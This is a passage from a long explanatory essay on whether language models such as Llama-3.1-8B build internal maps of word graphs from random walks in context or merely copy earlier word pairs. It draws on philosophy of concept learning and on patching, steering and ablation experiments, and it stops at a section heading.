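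Steele and Stefánsson reject "something else" as a general solution because, to understand it, a person would have to grasp the complete set of possibilities and subtract the ones they can name. It is hard to see how they could grasp possibilities they can't describe. De Canson replies that the same difficulty applies to many ordinary ideas. A layperson who hears that physicists have two candidate theories of fundamental physics may understand those theories no better than "some other theory".

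In the days-of-the-week experiment, whether the new ring counts as an expansion or a refinement depends on what the possibilities describe. If they describe the days, Monday can be next to Wednesday in this text and still keep its place in the calendar. The new ring is then a refinement, because it adds another way to distinguish the days. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that the calendar circle survived in the representations and the new ring appeared in other directions.

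If the possibilities are about which day comes next, the calendar order and the new order compete. The new ring is then an expansion or, on de Canson's view, a split in "some other order". This description fits the model's predictions better, since they largely stopped following the calendar.

### Fodor's puzzle about new concepts

Psychologists and philosophers have argued about a similar problem in how people learn concepts. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can't give anyone a new basic concept. To test whether "zib" means a red, round thing, for example, a child must already be able to think of red, round things, and so must have the ideas of red, round and "both". On his account, learning only connects new words to things the child could already express.

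Fodor's argument would support the view that the model selects a structure it could already represent. If Llama learns the grid by testing whether the words lie on a grid, it must already be able to represent words on a grid. But the argument assumes that learning consists of testing hypotheses, and a model might do the task by copying word pairs, without testing any hypothesis about grids.

The psychologist Amy Perfors and colleagues reply by distinguishing the hypotheses that a learner could construct with its existing resources from those it has constructed so far. They compare this to a typewriter, which can produce any English document but has produced only the pages that someone has typed on it. Learning can add to the hypotheses constructed so far even if the range of possible ones never changes.

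Llama probably has to do something like this, because it can't store a separate probability for each of the 2.6 trillion ways to place the words on the grid. Over a prompt of 1,400 words, the residual streams of all 32 layers contain about 184 million numbers, or less than one for every 14,000 placements.

However, a learner could start with all the placements equally likely and keep only a record of which words had followed which, since that would be enough to work out the probabilities later. It would contain no particular grid until it used the record to construct one. Induction circuits keep much the same record, so finding the record in a model doesn't show whether the model ever constructs the grid.

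A follower of Fodor can accept all this and still say that the learner's expressive power didn't grow, because everything it constructed was already within its reach. The reply by Perfors and colleagues shows that this argument concerns only the set of hypotheses a learner could construct, which limits the argument without refuting it.

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey makes the stronger claim that children can build concepts that their earlier ones couldn't express. Carey's main example is counting. Young children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean. They then learn the meanings of the first few words, one at a time over many months. Eventually they notice that each step along the list goes with one more object, and they learn what the remaining number words mean all at once. Carey calls this process bootstrapping.

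Graph tracing resembles the early part of this process, in that the model learns which words follow which in the walk before its predictions are reliable. The children's breakthrough comes later, when they use the pattern to understand words whose meanings nobody has taught them. To learn the concept and not just the list, the model would have to take the corresponding step of using the grid to predict a link that hasn't yet appeared in the walk.

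Fodor's followers also reply to Carey that a child must already be able to think "one more" to notice that each number word means one more than the last. If so, Carey's account explains how a child combines ideas but does not settle where those ideas came from.

### Three levels at which a model could gain a possibility

Whether Llama gains a possibility while reading a walk depends on what kind of thing the possibility is.

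| Level | What counts as a possibility | Does reading add any? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sequences | Any text the model could assign a probability to | No |
| Structures the network can encode | Any arrangement of representations that some prompt would produce | No |
| Structures active in the current computation | Any arrangement that the model's present state contains and can use | Perhaps |

After any text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, apart from rounding errors in the computer. Every possible walk therefore has some probability from the start, and no token sequence is new in that sense. Even if the model gave each of 1,400 words a probability of only one in a billion, the whole sequence would have a probability of $10^{-12{,}600}$, which is still above zero. Mahtani's view fits well at this level, since the model has a disposition towards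 every sequence, including those it has never processed. But the model can give a sequence a probability without representing the pattern behind it.

Reading a prompt doesn't expand the set of structures the network can encode, because the fixed weights already determine which representations each prompt would produce. The grid is in this set, since a prompt produced it in the experiment. Fodor's argument holds for the model at the level of what it can encode. Training can change the set, so awareness could grow at this level only during training.

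The third level is the only one at which reading could add a possibility. The representations of the sixteen words don't form a grid at the start of the walk, but they do later. This level corresponds to the pages someone has already typed, and it is closest to what decision theorists mean by awareness. They ask which possibilities a person is considering, so a person can be unaware of something they could easily have thought of.

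The case for growth at this level is incomplete. The plotted grid is a composite of class means from sixteen prompts, so no single position in any prompt has to contain the whole grid. An attention head can read from every earlier position, so all the pieces may be available when the model predicts the next word, but the plot doesn't show that the model combines them.

A possibility also has to make a difference to the person who considers it. Someone who realizes that the film might be a drama may decide not to go. If the grid is a by-product of copying and has no effect on the predictions, the model has acquired a new arrangement of vectors without considering anything new. It would instead gain much smaller possibilities, one for each of the grid's 48 steps that it can now repeat.

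The theories also treat awareness as all or nothing, meaning a person either considers a possibility or doesn't. The representations change gradually, so calling the change awareness growth would require a threshold, and the measurements don't provide one.

### The gap between the old order and the new one

The days-of-the-week experiment comes closest to a test of this view, because Llama's predictions largely stopped following the calendar before they started following the new ring. People can be in a similar position when they find that their theory is wrong but haven't yet thought of a better one. Thinking of a better one would be awareness growth.

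A Bayesian learner with a fixed set of hypotheses would also show this gap. Suppose that it considers three from the start:

- The days follow the calendar. After the first day of a pair, each of its two calendar neighbours has a probability of 0.45, and each of the other five days has 0.02.
- The days have no order, so each has a probability of 1/7.
- The days follow the new ring, so each of the two new neighbours has a probability of 0.5.

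The learner initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to the calendar order, one in a million to the new ring, and almost all of the rest to there being no order. It then reads pairs of neighbours from the new ring, none of which are neighbours in the calendar.

| Pairs read | Calendar | No order | New ring | Predicted chance of a calendar neighbour | Predicted chance of a new neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
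| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 6 | below 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 | below 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| 12 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

After four pairs, the learner no longer uses the calendar order and predicts as if the days had no order. The new ring dominates its predictions only after eight to ten pairs. The learner never gains a hypothesis, and the gap arises because "no order" starts out far more probable than the new ring. The numbers are illustrative and don't predict how long the gap should last in Llama, but the example shows that a gap isn't evidence for awareness growth.

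Copying could also produce a gap in which the model follows neither order. A single pair is enough to contradict the calendar, but the new ring has fourteen ordered pairs to learn, and each appears on average once in 28 words. A model that quickly stopped relying on the calendar would still need time to learn the new pairs one by one.

The change can also be described as growth in awareness. A learner that at first considered only the calendar and "no order" would fall back on "no order", then come to consider the new ring and move its credence there. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended reverse Bayesianism to cases where discovering something new rules out an old possibility. Their extension doesn't quite fit Llama, which dropped the calendar before discovering the new ring.

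In the Bayesian account, the new ring gains on "no order" by a factor of 3.5 with every pair, even during the gap, when the predictions barely change. If the model instead came to consider the new ring only at the end of the gap, it should show no sign of the ring before then. An experimenter could test this by looking for the ring in the representations at several points during the gap. A ring that grew steadily clearer from the first pairs would count against a late discovery, though it wouldn't decide between Bayesian updating and copying, because neighbour mixing would also strengthen the ring gradually.

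## Does the map inside the model drive its predictions?

If "milk" has a new meaning in Llama-3.1-8B, or the model now takes a new possibility into account, the grid in its representations should affect the words it predicts. If the grid is a by-product of copying, it might not affect them. Plots can't distinguish these cases because they show only that the information is present.

Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read some property out of a model's vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a probe may pick up information "leftover" from earlier processing, which no later part of the model uses. Researchers call a representation inert if they can read it out of the model but it plays no part in the answer.

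In the grid task, for example, Park and colleagues found that the class means in the last layer closely match the spectral drawing of the grid. But the model uses the last layer's output at each position only to predict the next word. There are no later attention heads to read it from another position, so each prediction uses only one of the many vectors averaged to make the plot.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models, with two layers and one attention head in each, on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the last opening bracket that is still open. In the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe used didn't lower accuracy. Blocking the single attention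 link to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Other tests suggested, though, that the models did use depth and distance to determine where to attend.

A model may also use information that probes recover poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the vectors for the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these vectors, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

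### Patching and steering

To test whether a model uses a representation, experimenters change it and let the rest of the computation run. In activation patching, they overwrite a vector with one that the same model produced for a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for this method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

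*PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the vectors from the first run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector carried enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

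Steering adds the same vector to the representations in many runs. The vector is usually the average difference between two sets of prompts, so it contains only what the prompts in each set have in common. A patch contains everything in the donor prompt's representation at the patched position, which makes it more powerful but harder to interpret.

### Moving a word to another place on the map

Park and colleagues' test changes only the model's vector for the last word of the text. Suppose the walk has reached "milk" and the experimenters want to move it to the place of "phone", whose neighbours are "mango" and "code". They set the first two principal components of the vector for "milk" to the average values for "phone" over the last 200 words and leave the rest unchanged. The move succeeds if the model's top prediction is then "mango" or "code". They tried every possible target in each of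 1,000 contexts, for a total of 15,000 cases on the grid.

| Change to the last word | Ring: top word is a neighbour of the target | Ring: probability of the target's neighbours | Grid: top word is a neighbour of the target | Grid: probability of the target's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.16 |
| Random vector | 17% | 0.19 | 16% | 0.17 |
| Two components | 61% | 0.60 | 57% | 0.55 |
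| Three components | 77% | 0.76 | 68% | 0.65 |

The scores with no change are above zero because two words can share a neighbour. On the grid, a neighbour of the current word is also a neighbour of a randomly chosen target about 14% of the time. On the honeycomb, the top word was valid in 7% of cases with no change, 30% with two components and 42% with three.

The components clearly affect the prediction, but the map doesn't show everything that affects it. Two components are enough to draw a ring, yet adding a third raised the success rate from 61% to 77%. Park and colleagues call the method "rather rudimentary" and conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

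Copying could also produce this result. Giving "milk" the leading components of "phone" makes their representations more similar, so an induction head would retrieve "mango" or "code" from the earlier steps, which were intact because the experimenters changed only the last word. If so, the coordinates matter because they help identify the word, and the model doesn't have to work out which words are close together on the grid.

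The layer they changed also matters, and their description of the test doesn't include it. In a late layer, moving "milk" towards "phone" could raise the scores of "mango" and "code" directly, because those words lie near "phone" in the same directions.

### Transplanting the state of another walk

Kowalyshyn and colleagues patched whole vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. They made 200 pairs of 1,400-word prompts. Each pair had one walk on a grid and one on a ring, both ending on the same word. They then ran the model on each ring prompt, replacing the prompt's last vector at one layer with the one from the paired grid prompt.

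They measured the model's preference between the graphs as $\Delta$, the average score (before conversion to probabilities) of the last word's grid neighbours minus the average score of its ring neighbours. The effect of a patch is

$$E=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{ring}}}{\Delta_{\text{grid}}-\Delta_{\text{ring}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patched run favours the grid as strongly as the grid prompt does. The average effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

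The figure for layer 30 is the least informative because the layers are numbered from 0 to 31, so only one layer remained after the patch. Patching the output of the last layer would give exactly 1 for any task and any mechanism, because the model computes its next-word scores from that vector alone. A late patch can therefore carry over the grid run's finished prediction, whether the model got it from a map or by copying.

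This effect was sharp in the bracket models. Patching before the attention step that finds the matching bracket recovered none of the lost accuracy, and patching just after it recovered all of it, because by then the vector contained the result of the search. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model, where a mismatch in layer numbering caused the patches to carry nearly final information at every layer. As a result, the apparent recovery was uniformly high and exceeded the expected maximum.

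The effect of 0.598 at layer 16 is more interesting because 15 layers remain. By that point, the model has already formed over half of its preference for the grid. Attention heads in the remaining layers can still read the ring walk earlier in the prompt, which may be why the transfer is incomplete.

The patched vector could encode that the words are on a grid, or only that the next word is probably "sand" or "bird", and the measure can't distinguish the two. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes the same limitation in experiments on the instruction-tuned version of the model. Patching the residual stream showed the latest layer at which the change worked, but not which heads had brought the information in. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also checked the scores of links that were missing from the ring prompt, which bears on whether the model can predict steps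 it has never seen.

**Steering towards the grid.** To avoid carrying over one prompt's answer, they averaged the last vector over 1,000 grid prompts and subtracted the average over 1,000 ring prompts. They added multiples of this difference to the last vector in 500 new ring prompts, at layers 20 to 28. As controls, they used a random vector of the same length and a vector computed after shuffling the "grid" and "ring" labels.

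| Strength | Grid-minus-ring vector | Random vector | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The effect grows with the strength of the added vector and reverses when the vector is subtracted, while both controls stay near zero. So a direction shared by many grid prompts pushes the predictions towards grid neighbours.

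However, recovering 0.449 requires adding five times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. Adding the difference once, which moves an average ring state to an average grid state, recovers only 0.087. Patching a single layer in the same range, layer 26, recovers 0.860. Most of what the patch transfers is therefore specific to the prompt or the current word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues likewise conclude that the model has a broad grid-or-ring direction alongside finer information that a single vector can't capture.

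The direction might reflect how common each word is rather than the shape of the graph. The four middle words make up a third of the steps on a grid walk but only a quarter on a ring walk, where every word is equally common. If the words kept the same places in all the prompts, a vector that only raised the scores of the middle words would favour grid neighbours. Neither control rules this out, because neither preserves differences in word frequency.

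### When changing one position does nothing

Changing a representation at one position may have no effect even if the model uses that representation. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a simple task, such as putting a word in capitals or repeating it. From the vector at the last token of the examples, a classifier could identify with 100% accuracy which of eight tasks the model was doing. Replacing that vector with the average vector from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. Setting it to zero at layer 14 also left the model's accuracy at 100%.

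Information about the task was spread over many positions. In prompts for the repetition task, replacing the layer 8 vectors at all the example tokens with vectors from the capitals task made the model switch to capitals 96% of the time. Replacing only the vectors at the examples' answer tokens worked 94% of the time, and replacing only those at the input tokens never worked.

That was a favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs, replacing the answer tokens switched the task only 16.7% of the time on average, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Cheng and Zhang argue that the model stores the format of the answers more than the task itself, because adding a full stop to the capitalized answers prevented any transfer.

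In a 1,400-word walk, each word occurs dozens of times, so many of those occurrences may carry the same information about the grid. If an experiment changed the vector for one earlier occurrence of "milk" and found no effect, that would be weak evidence that the map doesn't affect predictions. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the vector for the last word, which the model has to use to make its prediction.

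### Removing the map

jackransome tried to remove the map from Llama-3.1-8B. The ten runs with a fixed layout had put the map in nearly the same pair of directions, and a second PCA on those pairs gave three directions that accounted for 93.3% of the variation among them. jackransome removed those three from the model's representations on ten new prompts of 1,500 words, then combined this with removing 32 copying heads.

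| What was removed | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Three random directions | 89.7% |
| The map's three directions | 69.5% |
| 32 copying heads | 28% |
| The map's directions and 32 copying heads | 20% |

In Arditi's experiments, only removing previous-token heads destroyed both accuracy and layout. The post mistakenly attributes this result to induction heads. Its "copy heads" are probably the previous-token heads.

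Removing the map's directions lowers performance by about 20 points, which is evidence that the model uses something in them. But the control, which removes random directions, makes the effect look more specific to the map than it is. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of a typical vector, so removing them changes almost nothing. The map's directions contain much more of what distinguishes the words. In the toy model of neighbour mixing, the two directions that form the grid account for over a third of the variance among the sixteen words. Removing them makes the words harder to tell apart, which would impair a copying circuit whether or not it uses a map.

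Matsutani and colleagues used a stricter control in Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on a different task in which the model had to predict the word two steps away. They scaled the random change to the same size as the change that removed the graph directions. When the prompt contained no worked demonstrations from other graphs, the random change did more damage than removing the graph directions in 14 of 15 combinations of model and graph. This control may be too strict, since a large random change can move a vector far from anything the model normally produces. For jackransome's experiment, a fairer comparison would be to remove three other directions among the fifteen in which the sixteen word averages can differ.

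Removing a few directions may not remove all the information about the graph, so the 69.5% that remains doesn't show how much the model can do without the map either. Matsutani and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and removed the directions it found. After 20 rounds at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, a new probe still distinguished neighbours from other pairs with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.78 before any removal and 0.5 for chance.

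The combined ablation tests whether the map matters separately from the copying heads. If the map's directions affected predictions only through what those heads wrote there, removing the directions as well should make no further difference. Doing so lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%. jackransome reports that the losses also added up when only the top two copying heads were removed, and infers that other parts of the model help build the map and that the two heads also contribute in ways that don't involve it.

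We can't tell from the fall to 20% how large the separate contribution is, because accuracy was already close to chance. jackransome puts chance at 18.8%, which assumes every word is equally common. On a real walk, guessing evenly among the sixteen words scores about 20%, so the model with both removed was at chance.

The interventions support a limited causal role for the map. Changing two or three of its components redirects most predictions, and removing its directions lowers accuracy. But the model keeps most of its accuracy without those directions and loses most of it without the copying heads, so the map isn't the whole mechanism. The simplest account that fits both results is that previous-token heads write information about neighbours partly in the map's directions, and induction heads use some of it to find the right step to copy. This agrees with jackransome's conclusion that the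 map is part of how the copying heads work, and it doesn't require the model to use distances on the map for anything else.

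## Does the model predict transitions it has never seen?

Moving or removing the map changes the model's predictions, but a copying circuit could explain those effects. A stronger test uses a link that never appeared in the text. For example, a walk on the sixteen-word grid might visit "milk" and "sand" many times but never step from one to the other. An induction circuit predicts B after A because B followed A earlier, so it has no such step to copy. A model that has inferred the grid can still predict the step, because milk–sand is the only link that would complete the grid.

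The difficulty of this test depends on what counts as new. A five-word stretch of a walk can be new even if every pair of adjacent words in it has appeared before. The step from "sand" to "milk" can be new even if the text contains "milk sand", but then the model only has to treat links as running both ways. In the strict test, the two words never appear next to each other in either order.

Passing the strict test would be strong evidence of inference, but failing it would be weak evidence against, because even a model that inferred graphs perfectly might well conclude that this grid has a gap. The walk visits "milk" about 117 times in 1,400 words. If the link to "sand" existed, the chance of never taking it from "milk" would be $(3/4)^{117}$, or about one in 400 trillion.

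### The memorization baselines

Park and colleagues didn't withhold any links. Their one-shot baseline, $p_1$, is the probability that the current word has already appeared in the text. The two-shot baseline assumes that the model must see a word twice, so for a text of $l$ words drawn at random from $n$ it subtracts the probability of exactly one appearance:

$$p_2=p_1-\frac{l}{n}\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l-1}$$

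For the grid of 25 words, these give:

| Words of text | One-shot baseline | Two-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 200 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Accuracy above these curves would be stronger evidence that the model does more than copy, since an inefficient copier would fall below them. A model could in principle exceed them by assuming that links run both ways. When a walk reaches "sand" from "milk" for the first time, a copier has no earlier successor of "sand" to use, but this model could predict a return to "milk". That step is always valid, so the model would score nearly 1 from the second word on.

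Llama shows nothing like this. On honeycomb graphs with 48, 70, 126 and 286 words, its accuracy was generally below both baselines. Park and colleagues suggest that a different process may be at work. They may be right, but because Llama did worse than a perfect copier would, these results don't show that it can do anything a copier can't.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) uses a more realistic baseline, counting how often in the actual walks the current word has already started a step once or twice. Unlike the formulas, this baseline accounts for a walk visiting corners less often and tending to return to places it has just left.

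The work runs the task on models with nominally 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. At each size, it uses the same walks to compare an ordinary model, a grown model that duplicated its layers during training, and a looped model that reuses a block of layers. This comparison is relevant to copying because, in the work's other tests at 3 billion parameters, removing many induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one.

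However, the grid test can't separate copying from inference, because it doesn't withhold any links from the walks. Differences between model sizes would also be hard to interpret, because the smallest models trained on about 210 billion tokens, the middle ones on 419 billion, and the largest on only 100 billion, with a different mix of text.

### New walks made of familiar steps

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether a model can predict walks that it hasn't read before. They gave Gemma-2-27B a random walk on a six-by-six grid of 36 common words, up to 1,024 tokens long, and inserted a five-word test walk. They chose test walks that were valid on the grid but had no four-word stretch in common with the rest of the text. There were three conditions:

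- In the short context, the test walk came between positions 5 and 64.
- In the long context, it came within the last 64 tokens.
- In the long context with a repeat, it came within the last 64 tokens and had also appeared once near the start.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the model's scores for neighbours of the current word with its scores for other words. The scores were about the same in the short context, but neighbours scored much higher in the long one. Whether the test walk had appeared earlier made almost no difference, with an effect size (Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.10. They infer that the model uses a learned representation of the graph rather than relying solely on copying.

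The result rules out a model that depends on finding a long stretch of text to repeat, but not one that copies pairs of adjacent words. The grid has 60 links, or 120 possible steps, so each step occurs about 8.5 times in 1,024 words, and the model had very probably read each step of every test walk several times. The repeat raised the count for each of its four steps from about 8.5 to 9.5, which should hardly matter to a model that copies pairs.

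New four-word stretches are also easy to find on this grid, because it allows 1,464 four-word stretches and a 1,024-word text contains at most 1,021. Testing the model on new pairs would have required deliberately leaving some pairs out of the walk.

Hosseini and colleagues also measured how straight a path the representations follow from word to word, using the angle between one change in the residual stream and the next. In layers 15 to 25, the paths through the test walks were straighter in the long context than in the short one ($d=0.75$). Across five context lengths, average straightness correlated almost perfectly with the neighbours' scores ($r=0.99$). However, that correlation is over five points, both measures rise with the length of the text, and the researchers didn't alter the paths to see whether the predictions changed.

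### Withheld pairs on a hidden grid

Their second experiment is much closer to the strict test. The walk took place on a four-by-four grid, and each node had four words of its own. On each visit, the text showed one of the four at random, so the model saw a sequence drawn from 64 words and had to work out which ones belonged to the same node. In one condition, Hosseini and colleagues excluded certain word pairs from the text, even though their nodes were neighbours, and then presented those pairs in the test walks.

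This design largely avoids the problem that a link missing from the text looks like a link the graph doesn't have. The hidden grid has 48 possible steps between nodes, and each can appear as any of 16 word pairs, which makes 768 pairs. In 2,048 words, each pair appears about 2.7 times on average, so roughly 50 would be missing by chance. A missing pair is therefore poor evidence that the grid lacks that step.

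| Comparison on the hidden grid | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|
| Long context above short context | 2.7 |
| Withheld pairs above short context | 2.2 |
| Long context above withheld pairs | 0.78 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical result for a withheld pair beat about 99% of results in the short context, but only about 22% of results for ordinary test walks in the long context. The model did well on withheld pairs, though seeing a pair still helped.

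This result could be weaker than it appears, depending on how it was measured. Hosseini and colleagues describe success as a higher combined score for all the valid neighbours than for the other words, and a word in the middle of the hidden grid has 16 valid successors. If the test of withheld pairs used the same combined score, most of the total could have come from successors the model had already seen after that word. The withheld word's score alone would show whether the model predicted the unseen transition.

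### Copying by resemblance

Even if the withheld words themselves scored well, the model might have predicted them by copying. Hosseini and colleagues chose the four words at each node to be similar in meaning, with one node for animals, another for food and so on. Suppose the animal node has "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cow", the neighbouring food node includes "bread", and the text never contains "dog bread". It probably contains "cat bread" and "horse bread". An attention head that treats "cat" as a partial match for "dog" would copy "bread" without representing a grid.

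A rough calculation reproduces the order that Hosseini and colleagues found, with withheld pairs well above invalid ones and below seen ones. If "bread" follows each of the other three animals 2.7 times, and the head gives a similar word a third of the weight of an exact match, the withheld pair scores $3\times 2.7/3=2.7$. A pair that the model has seen gets another 2.7 from its exact matches, for a total of 5.4. Invalid pairs, whose words come from nodes that aren't neighbours, score zero.

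Induction heads can make at least one kind of partial match. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) study small transformers that predict sequences in which each token depends on the last few. They prove that a two-layer circuit can also produce smoothed counts. Earlier theory treated induction heads as exact counters, which give zero probability to any continuation that hasn't appeared. Language models before neural networks used similar smoothing to handle word combinations missing from their data.

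When only the last token matters, their formula for the probability of the next token $m$ becomes

$$p(m)=\frac{c/|V|+e^{\beta}N_{\text{same}}(m)+N_{\text{other}}(m)}{c+e^{\beta}N_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{same}}(m)$ is how often $m$ has followed the current word, and $N_{\text{other}}(m)$ is how often it has followed any other word. $N_{\text{same}}$ and $N_{\text{other}}$ are the totals over all $m$. The number $\beta$ sets how much more weight the head gives to exact matches. The constant $c$ comes from attention to a marker at the start of the text and spreads a little probability evenly over the vocabulary $V$. Trained models developed the attention patterns that the theory predicts.

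When several earlier tokens matter, the same circuit gives some weight to places where only part of the recent text matches. This fits the six-by-six grid well. If the context contains no earlier copy of a four-word stretch, the circuit can use shorter matches, so new and repeated walks get similar predictions.

Smoothing of this kind doesn't explain the withheld pairs, though, because it gives a missing neighbour no more probability than an equally common wrong word. Suppose that "milk" has been followed by "bird", "house" and "plane" ten times each and never by "sand", its withheld neighbour. Suppose also that the text has 450 other steps, that $e^\beta=100$ and that $c=0$. Each seen neighbour gets a probability of about 0.30. If "sand" has followed other words 25 times, it gets $25/3450$, or about 0.007. "Sun", which lies diagonally from "milk" and isn't a neighbour, gets the same probability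 if it is equally common.

D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit matches identical tokens, but the explanation for the hidden grid requires matching similar ones. This is plausible in a large model because attention compares vectors and the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are similar, but D'Angelo and colleagues don't show that it happens.

The resemblance between a node's words could also come from the text. Words that share a node tend to follow the same words, so neighbour mixing would pull their representations together even if they had nothing in common at first. A copying head that matched these mixed representations could then predict pairs that never appeared in the text. Because the head would be using the reorganized representations to do so, the result would support part of what Park and colleagues claim as well as the copying account.

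### Random jumps in the walk

A model that has inferred the graph should also disregard steps it has seen that don't fit the graph. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by giving the walk a 1% chance of jumping to a random word at each step. They counted steps between words that aren't neighbours, both in the last 500 words of the text and in the model's predictions. The count stayed roughly constant in the text but fell to zero in the predictions once the text was long enough.

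Yang and colleagues had predicted this from their theory of repeated averaging. A copier that favoured the most frequent successor would do the same. In 1,400 words on the sixteen-word grid, "milk" is followed by each of its neighbours about 29 times and by a wrong word about once in total, so the errors would have little effect on such a copier. The test is evidence against a copier that picks one earlier occurrence at random, which would reproduce the errors at about the rate they occur in the text. The test doesn't show whether the model can predict unseen links, since every valid step appears many times.

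### Links missing from only one of two prompts

Kowalyshyn and colleagues checked unseen links in their patching experiment, which replaced the vector for the last word of a ring walk with one from a grid walk. They call a grid neighbour of the last word held-out if the two words never appeared next to each other, in either order, in the ring prompt. If the two graphs place the words independently, about 87% of grid links are held-out, because the ring has only 16 of the 120 possible links between 16 words.

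| Layer patched | Contrast for held-out links |
|---|---|
| 16 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 2.000 |

The contrast is positive when the patched model favours the grid's held-out links over the ring's. Kowalyshyn and colleagues correctly argue that the patch therefore does more than replay steps from the ring prompt. But the held-out links were missing only from the prompt that received the vector. The vector came from a run on a 1,400-word grid walk, in which each step occurs about 29 times. The model could have copied the answer from earlier in that walk, and a patch at layer 26 or 30 would carry it over.

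The figures for the earlier layer fit copying somewhat better. After a patch at layer 16, the later layers have to finish the computation with a text that lacks the held-out links, and the model still favours the ring. The patch may have had an effect despite the negative contrast, since the unpatched model probably favoured the ring even more. It was also hard to raise the scores of held-out links by steering with a single grid-minus-ring vector. Kowalyshyn and colleagues read the delay as a sign that evidence from local steps remains important.

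### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The grid of sixteen words allows a cleaner test. The experimenters would remove every step between "milk" and "sand", in both directions, and measure the probability of "sand" after "milk". They would need to compare this with the probability of a wrong word that copying by resemblance supports equally well.

To find one, suppose that a head treats two words as similar if they share a neighbour, and then copies what followed the similar word. Starting from "milk", this amounts to following routes of three steps. For example, "milk" and "box" share the neighbour "house", and "sand" follows "box". With the milk–sand link gone, these are the unseen words it can reach:

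| Word | Three-step routes from "milk" | Links in the walk | Would complete the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| sand | 2 | 3 | yes |
| mango | 2 | 3 | no |
| egg | 3 | 2 | no |
| code | 1 | 3 | no |
| rock | 1 | 2 | no |

"Mango" is a close match for "sand" because it has the same number of routes and the walk visits it equally often. A model that only copies pairs should rate the two words about the same after "milk". So should a model that copies using shared neighbours, though it should also favour "egg". Only a model that has learned something about the shape of the whole grid should rate "sand" higher than "mango".

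The experimenters would have to change the words' positions from trial to trial so that ordinary associations between words cancel out. They would also need to keep the model from inferring that a link does not exist because it hasn't appeared. One way is to begin the prompt with several complete examples, each with different words and a link that appears only late in its walk. The model could then learn that a link missing so far may still exist.

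Matsutani and colleagues take a similar precaution when they test whether the model can predict the word two steps away. They require the correct answer to appear somewhere in the walk, but discard any question where it appeared exactly two positions before or after the starting word.

The corresponding change for the hidden grid is to give each node four unrelated words and score each withheld word separately. If Gemma still predicted the withheld pairs, similarity of meaning couldn't explain it, and the model would have had to learn from the text that the four words play the same role. This would show that the model can group words by role, but not that it can complete a grid, because the text would still contain other pairs from the same two nodes.

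A preference for "sand" over "mango" would not show whether the preference comes from the map. To test that, the experimenters could remove the map's directions, as jackransome did, and check whether the preference disappears while the model still predicts familiar steps. Removing the directions requires access to the model's representations, but measuring the preference requires only next-word probabilities, so researchers could also measure it in models much larger than Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B.

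## Can the model use the new structure for another task?

The experiments so far tested whether a model can continue the walk, sometimes after a change to its representations. A person who knows the layout of a town can also give directions or name the shop two doors down from the bakery. Similarly, if the words have taken on places in a grid, a model should be able to answer questions about the grid as well as predict the next step.

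### Inert and deployable representations

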